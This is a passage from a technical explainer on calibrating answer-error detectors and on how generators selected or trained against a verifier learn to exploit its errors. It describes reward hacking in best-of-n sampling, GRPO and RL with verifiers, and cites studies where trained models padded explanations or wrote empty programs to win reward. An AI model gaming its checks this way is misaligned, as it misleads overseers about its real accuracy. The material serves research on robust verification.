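2. Run the saved questions and answers through the new version as text, without generating anything, and apply the frozen probe. The old labels still hold because the text is the same. Any change in the share of right or wrong answers above the threshold comes from the hidden states. A detector with its own weights can skip this step.
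3. Have the new version answer fresh questions, and label a sample of the answers that the system would release.
4. Recalibrate the scores and choose a new threshold if the risk is off target.
5. Retrain the detector if its ranking has become worse.

Re-scoring the saved answers needs no new labels, but it can't reveal new kinds of error, because the old version wrote those answers. Measuring the current risk requires labels for the new version's own answers. The number of released answers to label, for a 95% margin of error m around a risk r, is about

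n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/m²

| Expected risk | Margin of error | Released answers to label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5 points | 138 |
| 10% | ±3 points | 384 |
| 10% | ±2 points | 864 |
| 5% | ±2 points | 456 |
| 2% | ±1 point | 753 |

At 60% coverage, a developer needs 640 questions to get 384 released answers. The 256 withheld answers need labels only if the developer also wants to check the ranking or consider a lower threshold.

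Detecting a large increase in risk takes fewer labels than measuring the risk precisely. A developer whose system had a 5% risk could label 150 released answers and investigate if 13 or more are wrong. If the risk is still 5%, this check raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the risk has doubled to 10%, it detects the change about 75% of the time. This check might be enough after quantization, which rarely harmed Duan's probes, but the developer needs the larger sample after fine-tuning or a new release.

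Recalibration can also work with few labels, at least when it adjusts only one number. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) studied classifiers of blood-cell images after a change of scanner. Recalibrating with 16 to 32 labeled images gave most of the improvement that was possible with every image labeled. Even with every image labeled, the calibration error fell only from 0.348 to 0.070, still well above the 0.004 on the original data. An error detector will often need a larger sample, because 32 answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time contain only about three errors. The new threshold also needs the same safeguards against chance as the original one.

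Ranking is harder to check than risk. An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 300 right and 60 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.026, so a fall of 0.10 would be clear, but a fall of 0.02 could not be distinguished from sampling noise. If a probe's ranking has worsened even on the saved answers, the developer can try realignment first, because it needs no new labels. If the ranking is worse only on the new version's answers, the detector needs training on those answers, just as judges needed training on the answers of stronger generators. Until the new detector is ready, the safest choice is to keep serving the old version, because the old threshold is still valid for it.

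## When the generator is selected or trained to satisfy the detector

A detector that only withholds answers has no effect on what the generator writes, so its mistakes matter only as often as the generator happens to trigger them. They can matter more when a developer uses the detector's score as a target, either by sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one or by training the generator to score higher. Both methods favor high-scoring outputs, including wrong answers that the detector accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls such an answer a "hack". (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) If the verifier is fixed, the set of possible hacks stays the same during training, but the generator can produce them increasingly often.

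### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose a generator gives a right answer 60% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 39% of the time and a rare kind of wrong answer 1% of the time. The detector scores every right answer above every ordinary wrong one, but scores the rare kind highest. Its AUROC is 0.975. If the detector is used only to abstain, with a threshold that releases every right answer and no ordinary wrong one, the selective risk is 1/61, or about 1.6%.

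Now suppose the system samples n answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score. The result is wrong if any of the n answers is of the rare kind, or if all of them are ordinary wrong answers:

chance of a wrong answer = (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.39ⁿ

| Answers sampled | At least one of the rare kind | All ordinary wrong answers | Wrong answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
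| 2 | 2.0% | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 63.4% |

Sampling five answers helps a lot, but sampling 100 is worse than sampling one. A stricter threshold can't fix this, because the rare wrong answers have the highest scores. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar reversal in 2021. The accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter model improved up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem, then began to fall.

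An ordinary test of the detector could easily miss the problem, because 200 test answers would contain only about two of the rare kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy reachable with heavy sampling depends on how the verifier behaves at false-positive rates near zero, which tests with little sampling can't predict.

### How training makes rare errors common

Training the generator on the detector's score can make a rare error common, even when the system samples only one answer. The widely used method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the rewards of several responses to the same question, as does the abstention training described earlier. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

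Suppose the generator writes eight answers to a question that it never gets right, and the detector wrongly accepts one of them. The accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0. This gives the accepted answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training makes answers like the accepted one more likely. If such answers initially make up 1% of the generator's outputs, they appear in about 8% of groups of eight, and more often after each update that rewards them.

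When the reward is a graded score, hacks can also displace right answers. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original generator. The generator that best balances score and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

In the example above, suppose right answers score 0.9 and the rare wrong ones score 1.0. The ratio of rare wrong answers to right ones starts at 1 to 60, and training multiplies it by e^(0.1/β). Rare wrong answers then make up about 4% of the two kinds combined if β = 0.1, and about 71% if β = 0.02.

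A generator can't learn to trigger a verifier's random errors, so they do much less harm than systematic ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. In another, researchers built a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing a certain word, and the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is to train against.

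Even systematic errors are not always harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. In its experiments, hacking increased when the same flaw worked on more prompts, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

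### Measurements during training

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared a verifier's accuracy on responses from the original generator and from one trained to get higher scores from it. In their artificial task, a small language model had to double each of five numbers and add 5, so 1, 2, 5, 3, 8 becomes 7, 9, 15, 11, 21. It could make several attempts in one response. The verifier learned from the original generator's labeled responses. When those responses were less varied, the verifier became more accurate on them, but its accuracy on the trained generator's responses was poor, despite a training penalty for moving away from the original generator.

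Selection with a trained verifier still worked well in the same study's tests on competition mathematics. Choosing the solution that the verifier scored highest was about eight times as compute-efficient as using, without a verifier, a model fine-tuned on examples of repeated attempts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a verifier can become a worse training target even as it improves on a fixed test. Their verifiers see the reference answer, which makes their task easier than a detector's. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. The researchers then used this verifier and a rule-based checker to reward a 7-billion-parameter generator. For comparison, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each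 checkpoint.

After about 450 training iterations, the reward assigned by the verifier rose well above the reward assigned by GPT-4o, and the generator's accuracy later collapsed. Most of the responses that exploited the verifier contained no real solution. Even the best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when the verifier had not been fine-tuned.

The generator did not exploit the original verifier during training, although that verifier also accepted many nonsense answers in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find those flaws, so one successful run is limited evidence that a verifier is robust. The reward from a different verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

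*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a generator trained against a weakened checker while an exact checker scored every output. The task was to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can calculate which features determine each decision. The exact checker's score measures whether an explanation cites those features and leaves out irrelevant ones, not whether the decision is correct.

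Before training, they measured each checker's selection error, the chance that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting ties as one half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a different random seed.

| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
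|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Looks for the key features, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Asks only if the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
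| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough gave the trained model an average of 0.940 on 96 held-out cases, while the true score was 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, which could never lower its reward. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. With the checker that tested only the decision, almost every response soon got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

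Random errors did more harm here than in the studies that Gupta and Joshi cite, partly because each explanation involves ten features, so an error rate of 15% per feature affects about 80% of explanations. Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm in the single run that tested it, which ended with a true score of 0.865.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In ten runs on a second implementation, the checker that tested only whether the features were enough always lowered the true score relative to exact training. The drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues built their weakened checkers by hand or prompted an existing model, so they did not test a detector trained on the generator's own labeled outputs.

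A stronger verifier reduces the problem without removing it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a verifier that agreed with a panel of reference judges on 92% of decisions. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the verifier newly counted as met, but this share did not rise as training progressed.

### Why a learned verifier loses its guarantee

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the problem mathematically. Its verifiers read a solution step by step and report the first faulty step. In the simplest version, the learner has a finite set H of candidate verifiers and receives labeled solutions from a fixed distribution. It picks a candidate that makes no mistakes on those solutions. The theory assumes that at least one candidate is perfect.

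A candidate with a true error rate of at least ε gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding up this probability over all candidates shows that, to get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = (1/ε) × [ln |H| + ln(1/δ)]

With a million candidates, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, this is about 1,700 labeled solutions.

The guaranteed 1% is an average over the original distribution. Suppose the verifier is wrong on every solution of one kind and right on all others, and that kind makes up 1% of the original generator's output. If training raises that share to 50%, the verifier's error rate becomes 50%, although the guarantee was correct for the original generator. Feedback can have a similar effect without training. If the generator is shown which step the verifier rejected, it may change that step and try again, and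 the revised solution no longer comes from the distribution that the guarantee covers.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a "trustable" verifier. For most problems, it must reject every faulty solution, including kinds the original generator would never have written. Learning one requires correct solutions from a trusted source and a finite list of possible reasoning steps.

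If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, it can construct the wrong examples itself. At each point in a correct solution, it replaces the next step with every possible step that no correct solution takes there. Every faulty solution departs from the correct ones at some first step, and the examples cover all such departures. The formula for m still applies, but m now counts problems, each of which can produce many examples. A problem with one correct solution of 20 steps, and 1,000 possible choices at each step, produces almost 20,000 wrong examples.

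Such a verifier would reject a valid solution that is missing from the trusted set. When problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one per problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers. With a million candidates, even 250,000 examples can be too few to reliably learn a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions and no faulty ones. Some sets of candidates require far fewer examples. For instance, if 2ⁿ candidates differ only in which of n axioms they allow, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n.

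Nobody can list every possible step or every correct solution when solutions are written in ordinary language. Even the stronger guarantee requires the problems to come from the same distribution as before.

### Training the detector alongside the generator

A more practical response is to keep retraining the detector on the generator's new outputs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They repeated three steps:

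1. Train a small verifier on solutions from the original generator and those of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. Train the generator in two roles. In the "helpful" role, its reward favors correct solutions with high verifier scores. In the "sneaky" role, it favors incorrect solutions with high scores.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

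The sneaky role supplies the errors that the current verifier misses. To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues also trained generators on the verifier's score alone and counted the training steps until fewer than 20% of solutions were correct. Accuracy generally took longer to fall this far after each round of retraining. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the generator's pretraining compute, no generator fell below 20% within 8,000 steps after the first round. A verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust in the main two-role training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily learn the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

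Retraining can also teach a verifier to recognize a solution's style instead of its correctness. If 90% of helpful solutions are correct, 90% of sneaky ones are wrong, and the two roles write in different styles, a verifier that recognizes only style will be right 90% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues found that a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart with an AUROC close to 1 by the end of the first round, but only about 0.5 in the last. Under a different reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. The researchers inferred that the verifier was relying on style, but they did not test this directly.

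More recent methods train the generator and verifier together. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes RL-Tango, in which the verifier learns to judge individual steps from rewards based on final outcomes, and its judgments help train the generator. The survey reports that the generator produces better solutions and the verifier generalizes better.

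In *V₁* (2026), the generator's reward comes from real tests of its programs, while the verifier's reward depends on how closely its scores match the test results. Joint training produced a better generator than ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the generator wrote only one answer. But if the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator can collapse into writing empty programs, which are easy to judge correctly. As another safeguard, the verifier gets a positive reward only for scores near 0 or 1. This makes the scores less suitable for abstention, because training discourages a score of 0.6 even when an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

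Using one model to both generate and check answers can inflate rewards, because an update to the generator also changes the verifier and can make it accept more of the generator's outputs. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains such a shared model, using known labels and recent outputs to keep the checking accurate. This does not fully prevent inflated rewards, so it also adds a penalty for accepting outputs that fail the check.

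*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines two rewards, one from a correctness check and one from a second model trained to recognize whether outputs resemble human demonstrations. This reduced reward hacking, but training was sometimes unstable because the second model kept changing.

### When abstention feeds back into training

A detector used only for abstention faces the same pressure once its decisions affect later versions of the generator. This happens most directly when the generator is trained on the answers that the detector released. In an earlier example, a generator was right 60% of the time, and its detector released 54 right and 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. If the developer trains the generator on these 62 answers until its new outputs have the same mix, its accuracy rises to 87%, but the detector accepts every kind of error that remains. The detector now releases every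 answer, and selective risk is still 12.9%. If the new errors had been as easy to detect as the old ones, the risk would have fallen to 3.2%.

A developer applies the same pressure, more weakly, by revising prompts until more answers pass or by choosing between generators based on their release rates. People can also deliberately search for outputs that a detector wrongly accepts.

The developer can limit the problem by using reference solutions or tests, rather than the detector's score, to choose training answers. If the detector has to filter the training data, the developer should label a random sample of the new generator's answers before relying on the old threshold. The sample should include both withheld and released answers, because a detector retrained only on released answers would be trained on none of the errors that the old detector caught.
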